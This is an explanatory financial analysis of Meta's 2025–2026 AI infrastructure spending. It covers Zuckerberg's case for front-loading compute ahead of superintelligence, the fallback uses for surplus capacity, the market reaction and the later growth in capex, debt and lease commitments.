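# Zuckerberg's October 2025 case for building AI computing capacity ahead of superintelligence

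## What was Meta building before October 2025, and why?

On October 29, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the company should build computing capacity for artificial intelligence before expected demand required it, to be ready if superintelligence came within a few years. If it came later, he told analysts on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta would use the extra capacity to improve its advertising and social media business. The argument drew attention because Meta already planned to spend at least $70 billion that year on servers, data centers and similar assets, and warned of a bigger increase in 2026; its shares fell 8% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year*.

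Superintelligence roughly means AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work. Zuckerberg used a much stricter definition on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), where he described it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". He gave no testable definition on the October call three months later.

### Advertising, and no cloud to fall back on

Meta's core business is Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. People mostly use these apps for free, and advertisers pay to reach them. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta took in $51.2 billion of revenue, $50.1 billion of it from advertising (Meta, 2025). Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, brought in less than half a billion dollars and lost $4.4 billion. Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 10% higher, which accounts for nearly all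 of the 26% rise in ad revenue.

Both numbers depend partly on compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centers that train and run AI models, or the processing they do. AI models select the posts and videos each person sees, and better selections keep people in the apps longer. Other models select the ads. One system cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and a second ranks those. On the July call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, credited improvements to the ranking system, including more training capacity and more data, with raising conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's Feed and Reels in one quarter. Meta can therefore make money from a new server without renting it to customers.

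Microsoft, Google and Amazon run cloud businesses, which rent computing power to other companies, so if they build too much they can try to rent out the excess. Meta had no such business. When an analyst asked in July whether it might develop one, Li replied that Meta was "not really thinking about external use cases". It would have to find its own uses for whatever it built or start a new line of business.

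### Where $19.4 billion goes in the accounts

Meta's capital expenditures, or capex, were $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than double the $9.2 billion of a year earlier. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centers. Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in instalments.

The $19.4 billion reduces profit gradually, because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life and call the yearly charge depreciation. If a company buys $11 billion of servers and expects them to last five and a half years, depreciation lowers its profit by $2 billion a year over that period. Meta adopted that five-and-a-half-year estimate for certain servers and network equipment in January 2025. In its results for the previous year, Meta (2025) expected the longer life to reduce 2025 depreciation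 by about $2.9 billion. In the third quarter, depreciation and amortization (the same kind of charge for intangible assets) rose only from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion, while capex more than doubled. Most of the cost of the 2025 construction had therefore not yet reduced profit, and Li had already told analysts in July to expect a "sharp acceleration" of depreciation growth in 2026.

Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, reflects the spending sooner. Meta generated $30.0 billion from operations in the quarter and spent $19.4 billion on capex, which left $10.6 billion, down from $15.5 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow fell even though operations produced over $5 billion more cash than in the same quarter a year before.

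Meta's free cash flow also has to cover share buybacks, dividends and stakes in other companies. Meta held $77.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2024 and $44.4 billion at the end of September 2025.

### Llama 4 and the new lab

Much of Meta's urgency in 2025 came from a disappointing product, Llama 4. On April 5, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which are large language models that anyone could download. It called them its "most advanced models yet", according to Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth.

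Meta's trouble began with Maverick's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta featured the excellent rating in its launch, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had not released. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called this "sneaky" and a slight to the community that used Meta's models. LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by The Decoder (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please human voters. Meta then delayed Behemoth, which its engineers were struggling to improve enough to justify a release, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025). Meta also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI,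 Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had one.

None of this hurt Meta's revenue, which rose 22% in the quarter after the launch, but it did damage the company's claim to be among the leading AI developers. Zuckerberg seems to have taken that personally. By June 10 he was assembling a team of about 50 people and had rearranged the headquarters so they would sit near him, according to anonymous accounts summarized in RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, ‘Frustrated’ by Llama 4, Assembles Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Team* (2025).

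The largest single payment of the campaign went to Scale AI, a startup that labels the data developers use to train their models. Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, which valued the startup at $29 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (2025). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carried no voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal.

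On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. MSL combined Meta's AI product groups, the teams behind Llama, and FAIR, the company's long-standing fundamental research lab, with a new lab that was to develop the next generation of models and reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. The memo listed 11 recruits, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. One of the seven, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was MSL's chief scientist by the end of July. Zuckerberg also told staff he thought Meta could win because its existing business could pay for far more compute than smaller labs could.

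How much Meta paid for its recruits is harder to establish. The widely cited figure, signing bonuses of up to $100 million, comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was losing staff to Meta. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described offers of that size as rumored. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* also quoted Altman as saying that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted, though he had a clear incentive to say so. Li's statements are better evidence that Meta spent heavily. In October she said employee compensation was growing faster because of technical hires, particularly in AI, and she expected it to be the second-largest source of higher expenses in 2026, after infrastructure.

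In August Wang led another reorganization of MSL. Fortune's coverage (2025) cited analysts who said investors still wanted what Meta had always promised them, better products that sell more ads. The same month Meta paused most hiring in the division and was weighing job cuts, according to Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (2025). On October 22, a week before the earnings call, Meta cut about 600 positions in MSL's research, product and infrastructure teams but spared the new lab. The cuts were under 1% of Meta's workforce of 78,450, and they look more like a transfer of power to Wang's recruits than a retreat from the spending. The new lab had not yet released a model; its Muse family came out in 2026.

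### What "personal superintelligence" meant

Zuckerberg explained the purpose of the effort in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025. He wanted every person to have a highly capable AI that understands their goals and helps them reach those goals, such as making something, having an adventure or being a better friend. By contrast, he said, others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He expected people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He also expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which would benefit Meta's social media business.

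The letter states aims but contains no technical plan. Its evidence that superintelligence was "in sight" was "glimpses" of AI systems slowly improving themselves. On the call that afternoon, Zuckerberg gave the example of teams inside Meta that had adapted Llama 4 into agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm. He said this was happening in low volume and doubted it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings. His broader reason was that, at each step so far, the assumptions of the fastest AI progress had proved the most accurate.

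Press coverage picked out a different line, in which Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source (release for others to use and modify). Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back such releases. Zuckerberg denied any particular change of mind, but told analysts that sharing the very largest models might mainly help competitors.

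The word "everyone" in the letter matters for compute because a developer needs compute both to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses it. An assistant for billions of people would need a great deal of compute to run, and Li listed both training and running models among the uses Meta was preparing for. She did not expect the generative AI work to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, so advertising would have to pay for it until it did.

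### Prometheus and Hyperion

On July 14, two weeks before the letter, Zuckerberg named the first of the data centers. The industry measures such sites by the electrical power they can draw, and one gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025) reported that Prometheus, in Ohio, was to come online in 2026. It was planned at 1 GW, and Zuckerberg thought it would be the first cluster in the world to pass that mark. Hyperion, in Louisiana, was to reach 2 GW by 2030 and 5 GW in the years after, according to iAfrica. Zuckerberg also mentioned more "titan clusters" without giving details.

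Hyperion was originally smaller. In December 2024, Meta presented it as a $10 billion project with 4 million square feet of buildings and a little over 2 GW of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The site in rural Richland Parish covered 2,250 acres, according to Fortune (2026), or about a sixth of the area of Manhattan. Zuckerberg often said that Hyperion would cover a significant part of Manhattan's footprint.

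The $10 billion almost certainly did not include the servers. Reuters put the capital cost of AI data centers in late 2025 at more than $40 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate Prometheus and a complete Hyperion would together cost more than $240 billion. This fits Zuckerberg's statement in July, quoted by Converge Digest, that Meta would put "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute". Meta did not have to commit all of that at once. Li said it had to build the shells and the networking up front but would order servers, the largest part of the cost, only as it needed them. Meta also would not supply all the money itself, because in October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to finance Hyperion.

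### The 2025 budget

Meta's capital expenditures were $39.2 billion in 2024. Its published forecast for 2025 started well above that and rose with every quarterly report.

| Date of forecast | 2025 capex guidance | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $62.5 billion |
| April 30, 2025 | $64–72 billion | $68 billion |
| July 30, 2025 | $66–72 billion | $69 billion |
| October 29, 2025 | $70–72 billion | $71 billion |

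The largest increase in the spending forecast came in April, before MSL existed. Meta (2025) attributed it to additional data centers for AI and higher expected hardware prices, so part of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more compute. The July and October revisions raised only the bottom of the range. The midpoint of the final range was 81% above the 2024 figure.

Meta's spending priorities were also shifting. In January and April, Meta said that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business. It did not repeat this in its October results. When asked that day about the further growth planned for 2026, Li said that spending would rise in every area and that MSL's needs were growing the most.

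## What exactly did Zuckerberg argue, and does the reasoning hold?

Zuckerberg made his argument twice on the October 29 call, briefly in his opening remarks and at more length in reply to an analyst. According to Meta's transcript, he said some people expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought it would take five years, seven years or longer. He did not say which view he held or how likely he thought each was. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases".

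Zuckerberg said Meta would be "ideally positioned for a generational paradigm shift" if superintelligence came within a few years. If it took five years, seven years or longer, Meta would put the extra compute into its core business, which he said could profitably use much more than it had been getting.

If that still left a surplus, Meta could sell it. Zuckerberg told analysts that outsiders came to Meta "almost every week" asking for spare compute or for an API, a service that lets other companies' software send work to Meta's models. Meta had not yet offered either, but he was more open to the idea than Li had been in July.

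In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would slow new construction, accept "some loss and depreciation", and use the spare capacity as its needs grew.

### The evidence he offered

Zuckerberg gave the longer version in reply to Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan, who asked how Meta weighed its spending plans against the growth of the core business, how the plans would affect earnings and free cash flow, and whether Meta had a target for its cash. Li said the 2026 budget was unfinished and she had no targets to share, and neither she nor Zuckerberg gave a figure for earnings or free cash flow. Zuckerberg said Meta kept building to what it thought was an "aggressive assumption" and then finding that it wanted more compute than it had, especially in the core business. He concluded that a significantly larger investment was "very likely to be a profitable thing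 over some period".

Zuckerberg told the next analyst that Meta was running its apps and ads in a "compute-starved state", and admitted that this was an odd thing to say given how much it had built. By his account, the core business was short of compute partly because Meta was taking a lot of it "to advance future things", which weakens the evidence somewhat. Investors can see from this how Meta divided its compute, but not how much more the ads business could profitably use once the AI researchers had enough. Managers also tend to ask for more of anything they do not pay for. Li did say that the core business would put more capacity to "ROI positive" use (ROI is return on investment), but gave no rate of return.

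Zuckerberg had been blunter about the possible loss in a September 18 podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*), but he thought "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

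*I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Heath's own write-up of the interview for Sources, also quotes Zuckerberg calling an AI bubble "quite possible". Zuckerberg compared AI with railroads and internet fiber, where builders borrowed too much, demand lagged for a couple of years, and many builders went out of business, giving others a great opportunity to buy their assets. This is a decent argument for waiting, since a company with cash could buy data centers cheaply after a crash. But waiting would be a bad plan if superintelligence came before the crash, the possibility Zuckerberg wanted to prepare for.

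### A misread forecast

Meta's guidance for 2026 was easy to misread. Meta wrote that "capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in 2026 than 2025", meaning that spending would rise by more dollars than it had the year before. Reuters reported a forecast of "notably larger" capital expenses, and Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) described capex itself as notably larger. The two readings differ by tens of billions of dollars. Capex of $85 billion in 2026 would have been notably larger than the $71 billion midpoint of the 2025 range, but the $14 billion increase would have been less than half of the 2025 increase.

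Meta had spent $39.2 billion in 2024, so the 2025 midpoint meant growth of about $31.8 billion. Repeating that growth would bring 2026 capex to about $102.8 billion, and Meta was therefore telling investors to expect more than that. In July, Meta (2025) had predicted only "similarly significant" dollar growth, which implied 2026 capex of about $99 billion on the numbers it was using then. The guidance also left out much of what Meta would pay other companies for cloud computing, which is counted under expenses. By October 2026, Meta's capex guidance for the year was $135 billion to $145 billion, well above the minimum implied a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

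### The price of being two years early

Zuckerberg did not say what the worst case would cost, but a hypothetical example gives a rough idea. Suppose Meta buys servers two years before it needs them and spends $30 billion, roughly the amount by which its annual capex was growing in 2025. Meta depreciates most of its servers over 5.5 years, so these would lose about $5.5 billion of their value a year, or about $10.9 billion before Meta needed them.

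Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives during those two years, and G the amount Meta gains by having the servers ready if it does. Let u be the share of the servers that would have no other use if it does not. Assume that the rest, busy with ads or rented to customers, just cover their own cost. Building early then pays on average if

pG > (1 − p) × u × $10.9 billion

The table gives the gain that G must exceed.

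| Chance of early arrival (p) | All servers otherwise idle (u = 1) | A quarter otherwise idle (u = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $207 billion | $52 billion |
| 10% | $98 billion | $25 billion |
| 25% | $33 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $11 billion | $3 billion |

With a 10% chance of early arrival, G must exceed about $98 billion if the servers would otherwise sit idle, but only about $25 billion if Meta can find work for three quarters of them. Raising the chance of early arrival to 31% would lower the threshold by the same amount.

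Nobody can estimate p or G with much confidence. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked about profit margins in the AI cycle, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know the margins on Meta's new products. Meta knows far more about u, because it runs the ads business and hears from the companies that want its compute. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fallback uses. If the core business can use all the extra capacity at a profit, then u is zero, and Meta should build it even if superintelligence never comes.

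The example leaves out several costs. Tying up $30 billion for two years at 8% a year would cost another $5 billion. Chips also tend to improve, so a company that waits two years can usually buy more computing for the same money. Older servers may therefore be worth less than a company's accounts suggest. Meta has changed its estimate of server life. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts it at four to five years in 2023. With a four-year life, the loss in the example rises from $10.9 billion to $15 billion.

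Prices can also move in Meta's favor. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said outsiders were offering "a significant premium over what we paid" for its compute. If Meta can resell compute at a premium, it has not lost money by buying early.

The largest omission is probably the scale of the possible loss. Zuckerberg's "couple of hundred billion dollars" is about 18 times the loss in the example. If Meta wasted all of it, a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving early would justify the risk only if G exceeded $1.8 trillion.

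### Could the core business use the extra compute?

Meta's core business can take over chips bought to train frontier models only if they also suit ranking and ads. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while choosing an ad takes a small, quick calculation that Meta repeats an enormous number of times a day. Li told analysts that GEM, one of Meta's large ad models, was too expensive to run every time Meta chose an ad. Meta instead used it to train smaller models, which picked the ads. A surplus training cluster could produce a bigger GEM, but advertisers would benefit only to the extent that the smaller models could learn from it.

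The best reply is that the two kinds of work were becoming more alike. Zuckerberg said "three giant transformers", the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ran recommendations on Facebook, on Instagram and in ads. He planned to merge the three into one system. Meta was also testing an ad-ranking model that used more compute when choosing an ad, and it raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. The argument that the chips could be reused seems convincing, but it is less convincing that this could happen quickly, because engineers have to redesign and test the models before they can make much use of a sudden surplus.

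Returns could also fall as Meta adds compute. Zuckerberg said the improvement in recommendations and ads "shows no sign of being near the end". Better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% in the quarter and on Threads by 10%, and Li said one of Meta's newer ad systems had increased conversions for app ads by nearly 3%. But these gains came from better designs and more data as well as compute. Meta did not disclose how much compute each one took, so investors could not work out what another $30 billion of servers would earn.

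Li answered that small improvements are worth a lot to a business this large. The arithmetic partly supports her. Meta's ad revenue was running at about $200 billion a year, so the $5.5 billion of yearly depreciation in the example, which excludes electricity and other running costs, equals about 2.7% of it. A few successful upgrades might cover that. But Meta would need another 2.7% of revenue to cover the next $30 billion of servers, and it has presumably tried its best ideas first.

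In July 2026 Li reported "healthy scaling laws" in a large model that Meta was training on recommendation data, which suggests that the model improved predictably as Meta scaled it up. That is encouraging, but scaling laws usually describe diminishing returns, in which each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

AI progress might also damage the fallback. Meta wants its AI agents to shop for people, and Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, pointed out that this could disrupt the ad business that pays for them. An agent that compares prices doesn't need to scroll through Instagram. AI could reduce the value of ads long before it became superintelligent, and Meta would then have less use for spare compute during the period when Zuckerberg was counting on the fallback. Meta might make up the difference by charging businesses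 when its agents bring them sales, but that would be a new business rather than a fallback.

### Could Meta slow down?

Slowing construction would stop Meta from adding to a surplus, but it would not recover money already spent or cancel contracts. Li told analysts in October that Meta was keeping its options open by preparing data center sites that it could fill quickly later and by sharing costs with partners. Under the Blue Owl deal, Meta would pay 20% of the remaining cost of building the Louisiana data center and record its payments outside capex.

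Meta's obligations grew quickly after the call. OpenCapital, a financial data site, lists $58.1 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet started in the third quarter of 2025. By March 31, 2026, that figure was $182.9 billion, and some of the leases had 30-year terms, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Meta had another $237.7 billion of contracts that it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centers. Three months later, the lease payments had risen to $279 billion and the other contracts to $349.3 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*.

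Meta's ability to delay server orders, which Li pointed out in July 2025, is a real safeguard. But when she repeated the point in July 2026, she was talking about 2028 and beyond. For 2026 and 2027, Meta planned to get as much capacity as it could. It had also already committed some spending for the later years, since about $148 billion of the contracts that were non-cancelable as of March fell due after 2027. Some contracts were more flexible. For example, Meta had promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity but would owe less if the provider found other customers for it.

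In private, Li seems to have been more worried about the worst case than Zuckerberg was in public. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), she warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

### Would Meta have had the models?

Even if superintelligence arrived early, compute alone would not earn Meta much. Meta would also need competitive models, which MSL had yet to produce. On the call, Zuckerberg said he expected the company that was best at each AI capability to get "a large amount of the potential value", and he doubted that one company would be best at all of them. If so, a company with plenty of chips but a second-rate model would get rather little. If Meta had a 50% chance of having good enough models, a 10% chance of early arrival would become a 5% chance of profiting from it. In the example, if the servers had no other use, G would then have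 to exceed $207 billion instead of $98 billion.

Zuckerberg later admitted that he had little evidence that the investment would work. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026, he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to write a check for $100 billion or $200 billion and "we haven't seen the models yet" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). When he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work, Wang could offer only a gut feeling about where the team was heading, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格承认豪赌AI没底* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

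One reply is that compute helps a lab build good models. Zuckerberg told Heath that he wanted Meta to have far more compute per researcher than any other lab, and that he believed it already did. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments, and the promise of it may help recruit them. But Llama 4 disappointed despite Meta's heavy spending in 2024.

Meta could also earn something if another company built superintelligence first, since many businesses would probably want compute to run it and Meta could rent them some. Li argued in July 2026 that Meta could also put its capacity to good use in its own products, "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". Both uses make it less likely that Meta would waste the servers, but neither would bring the much larger gains Zuckerberg hoped for from the early arrival of superintelligence.

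### What would count against the strategy?

Zuckerberg presented building early as the right choice for Meta whatever happens. He treated higher demand than Meta had planned for as a reason to build more, but he did not say how much idle capacity, or how low a return, would be a reason to build less. Without a testable definition of superintelligence, investors also could not tell whether it had arrived.

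In Zuckerberg's defense, a good plan for an uncertain future should do reasonably well in most outcomes, so having an answer for each case is not a flaw. His claims about the fallback uses are also testable. Evidence against them would include Meta leaving servers idle for long, renting out compute for less than it cost, writing servers down early, or going several years with depreciation growing faster than the extra profit from ads. The late arrival of superintelligence would not be enough to count against him, because he allowed for it and a sensible bet can still lose money.

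## Why did the shares fall, and what did Meta go on to spend?

Within hours of the October 29 results, Meta's shares were down 8% at about $683 (Nusca, 2025, *Meta revenue soars, but so do AI expenses*). The next day they were down almost 14% in early trading, at a five-month low (Saifutdinova, 2025). They then recovered a little and were down 11% in the last hour of trading (Bloomberg, 2025, *Tech Stocks Slide on Meta's Big AI Spending Plans*), roughly where they closed. Meta had about 2.5 billion shares, worth roughly $750 each before the results, so the company lost a little over $200 billion of market value in a day.

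### What worried investors

The most alarming number in the results, an 83% fall in net income to $2.7 billion, was probably the least important. It resulted from a one-time tax charge of $15.9 billion, an accounting entry that cost Meta no cash. Without the charge, net income would have been about $18.6 billion, well above the figure for the same quarter of 2024. Meta paid $2.0 billion in tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Meta (2026).

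The spending outlook was worse news. Before the call, analysts were forecasting $97 billion for 2026, according to FactSet figures in Newsday. The article calls this "expenses", but it must mean capex, since Meta's total expenses were already heading for at least $116 billion in 2025. Meta's guidance implied 2026 capex of more than about $103 billion, at least $6 billion above the forecast. That gap is small next to a $200 billion fall in market value, so investors were presumably also raising their estimates for later years, or losing confidence that the spending would earn a return.

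Meta (2025) also warned that total expenses would grow at a "significantly faster percentage rate" in 2026 than in 2025, when it expected growth of 22–24%. Revenue was growing at 26%, so expenses were likely to grow faster than revenue and reduce profit margins. A rough calculation suggests this alone could explain the fall. If investors added $12 billion to their estimate of yearly expenses, about a tenth of the 2025 total, they would expect roughly $10 billion less profit a year after tax. The shares were trading at about 26 times yearly earnings (second-quarter 2025 earnings multiplied by four), so investors who expected the lower profit to last would value Meta at about $260 billion less.

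The two warnings overlap, because capex becomes an expense as the equipment depreciates. Infrastructure was also the largest reason Meta gave for the faster expense growth. Bloomberg's report pointed instead to Meta's plans to borrow for AI. The company's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of September 2025 to $58.7 billion three months later, according to Meta.

### Why did Alphabet's shares rise?

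Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on the same evening and planned to spend even more. It raised its 2025 capex forecast from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion, a bigger increase than Meta's, and told investors to expect a "significant increase" in 2026. Its shares still rose 5% after hours, so investors were willing to accept heavy AI spending from some companies.

The most obvious difference is that Alphabet and Microsoft have cloud customers. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 34% to $15.2 billion, so investors could see other companies paying for the kind of capacity it was building. Microsoft, which also reported that day, said it could not meet all the demand for its cloud services. Meta's AI spending earns its return mostly through better ads and recommendations, and that return is hard to separate from everything else that affects ad revenue.

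Alphabet's cloud business doesn't explain the whole difference, because the company had other good news, including a 33% rise in net income. But revenue doesn't explain it, since Meta beat analysts' revenue estimates by more than Alphabet did, about 3.6% compared with about 2.4% by Nusca's figures.

### What the analysts thought

Newsday noted that analysts seemed less worried than shareholders. Debra Aho Williamson, founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, called the spending "absolutely massive" and said the attention to it was justified, but thought 26% revenue growth made it clear that AI was working in Meta's ad products. Andrew Rocco, a stock strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told KPRC (2025) that the quarter was "not terrible" and that Meta's statements about the future were still positive. In a note excerpted in Briefly's *Meta Earnings*, Morningstar expected capex of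 over $100 billion in 2026 and warned of an "avalanche" of AI costs, but judged that the ad business was doing exceptionally well.

Williamson's argument is good evidence that Meta's earlier spending on AI paid off. It is weaker evidence about the spending still to come, because more of that was for MSL's unproven models.

Two investment banks, Oppenheimer and Benchmark, stopped recommending the shares on October 30, and several others lowered their price targets, according to CNBC reporting cited by Saifutdinova. Oppenheimer moved from "outperform" to "market perform" (in practice, from buy to hold) and withdrew its $696 price target.

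Shareholders had some reason to be wary, since Meta had already spent years on another expensive project with little revenue. Reality Labs, the division central to Zuckerberg's plans for a "metaverse" of shared virtual worlds, was still losing billions of dollars a quarter. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta can use spare servers to choose ads but has no such use for unsold headsets.

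On the call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what early, measurable signals from A/B tests gave Meta confidence in the return on its infrastructure, according to VectorShift's summary. (A/B tests compare users who get a change with users who do not.) Li's reply that spending would rise in every area, and most of all for MSL, did not really answer the question. Meta can estimate what a new ad-ranking model earns by A/B testing it, but it could not test MSL products that did not exist yet, so it had the least evidence of a return in the area where spending would grow fastest.

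In 2026, BMO Capital said Meta had the "least visible return on investment story among peers", according to Barchart. Melissa Otto, who heads research at Visible Alpha, wrote before the October 2026 results that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would benefit shareholders, Gerut reported.

### From $72 billion to about $140 billion

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, slightly above the top of its final forecast. Its forecast for 2026 started far higher and rose with each quarterly report.

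| Date of guidance | 2026 capex guidance | Midpoint | Capex in the quarter just reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | $22.1 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | $19.8 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | $31.1 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | $34.9 billion |

The October midpoint is almost double the 2025 figure. At that midpoint, capex would grow by about $68 billion in 2026, compared with $33 billion in 2025, so the "notably larger" growth would be about twice 2025's. Even the bottom of the January range was well above the $97 billion that analysts had forecast before the October 2025 call.

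Meta's October range also implies that spending would be heavily concentrated at the end of the year. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the range and $59 billion to reach the top. Either figure is more than Meta's capex for the whole of 2024.

### What happened to profit and cash flow

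The third quarter of 2026 is convenient to compare with the quarter Meta reported on the October 2025 call. The figures come from Meta (2026), Riley's *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* (2026), and the 2025 results.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion |
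| Operating margin | 40% | 20% |
| Cash from operations | $30.0 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capex | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, halved, mainly because of a legal settlement rather than AI. Meta took a $9.9 billion charge to settle with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without it, the margin would have been about 35%, so the settlement accounts for roughly three quarters of the decline. Even without the charge, costs rose 36% while revenue rose 26%. Investors had feared in October 2025 that costs would grow faster than revenue in this way.

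Meta's quarterly depreciation rose from $4.3 billion to $6.4 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, a fairly small part of the increase of about $15 billion in total costs. Research and development accounted for $8.7 billion of that increase. Meta's property and equipment, after depreciation, grew from $176 billion to $226 billion in the first half of 2026, which will lead to much larger depreciation charges.

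Free cash flow, by contrast, fell entirely because of capex, which rose by more than $15 billion while cash from operations rose by almost $3 billion. The settlement mattered much less here because Meta will pay it over the next decade. If operations produce about as much cash in the fourth quarter as in the third, free cash flow will be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion.

### Where the money came from

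Meta began by sharing the cost of buildings. Outside investors in the Blue Owl venture pay for most of Hyperion's construction, and Meta rents the site. Meta also formed a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for its data center in El Paso, Texas. Such deals reduce the cash Meta needs during construction, but Meta has to pay rent later.

Meta also sold bonds. Its long-term debt rose by almost $30 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and it raised another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which brought long-term debt to $83.7 billion at the end of June. On the same date it held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities, $6.6 billion more than its debt, down from a difference of about $15.6 billion nine months earlier. Meta had borrowed well ahead of its needs, but its commitments to future leases and contracts were far larger than the debt on its balance sheet.

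Meta saved some cash by buying back none of its shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It continued to pay dividends.

The job cuts of May 2026 saved much less. Meta cut about 8,000 people, at a cost of $1.2 billion in severance, and by the end of September it had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year earlier. If each of the 8,000 had cost Meta $500,000 a year (a guess, and perhaps too high), the cuts would save $4 billion annually, or about 3% of its 2026 capex. In October Meta also said it would move some investment from Reality Labs to AI. That could help more, since Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter.

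### Selling shares without votes

On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, called Class C. Riley reported that shareholders will receive one for every Class A or Class B share they own, once the change takes effect on January 19, 2027. This works like a two-for-one stock split, because each investor will have twice as many shares, each worth about half as much. Meta can then sell more Class C shares to raise money without reducing anyone's voting power.

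Ingham (2026) reports in *Meta loses $124bn in value* that Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes. Other shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike his spending, but they cannot outvote him.

The board also planned to give Zuckerberg Class C shares that he could sell to pay a proposed one-time California tax on billionaires. He had told the board that he was considering leaving the state over the tax, and that selling his existing shares to pay it would reduce his voting power to 53%. That would still have been a majority, so the award looks generous. In return, he promised to live in California for another eight years. A special committee of directors thought his leadership and presence in the state were worth the award. Brad Erickson, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, saw the deal as the board standing by a chief executive who had made long-term investors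 a lot of money.

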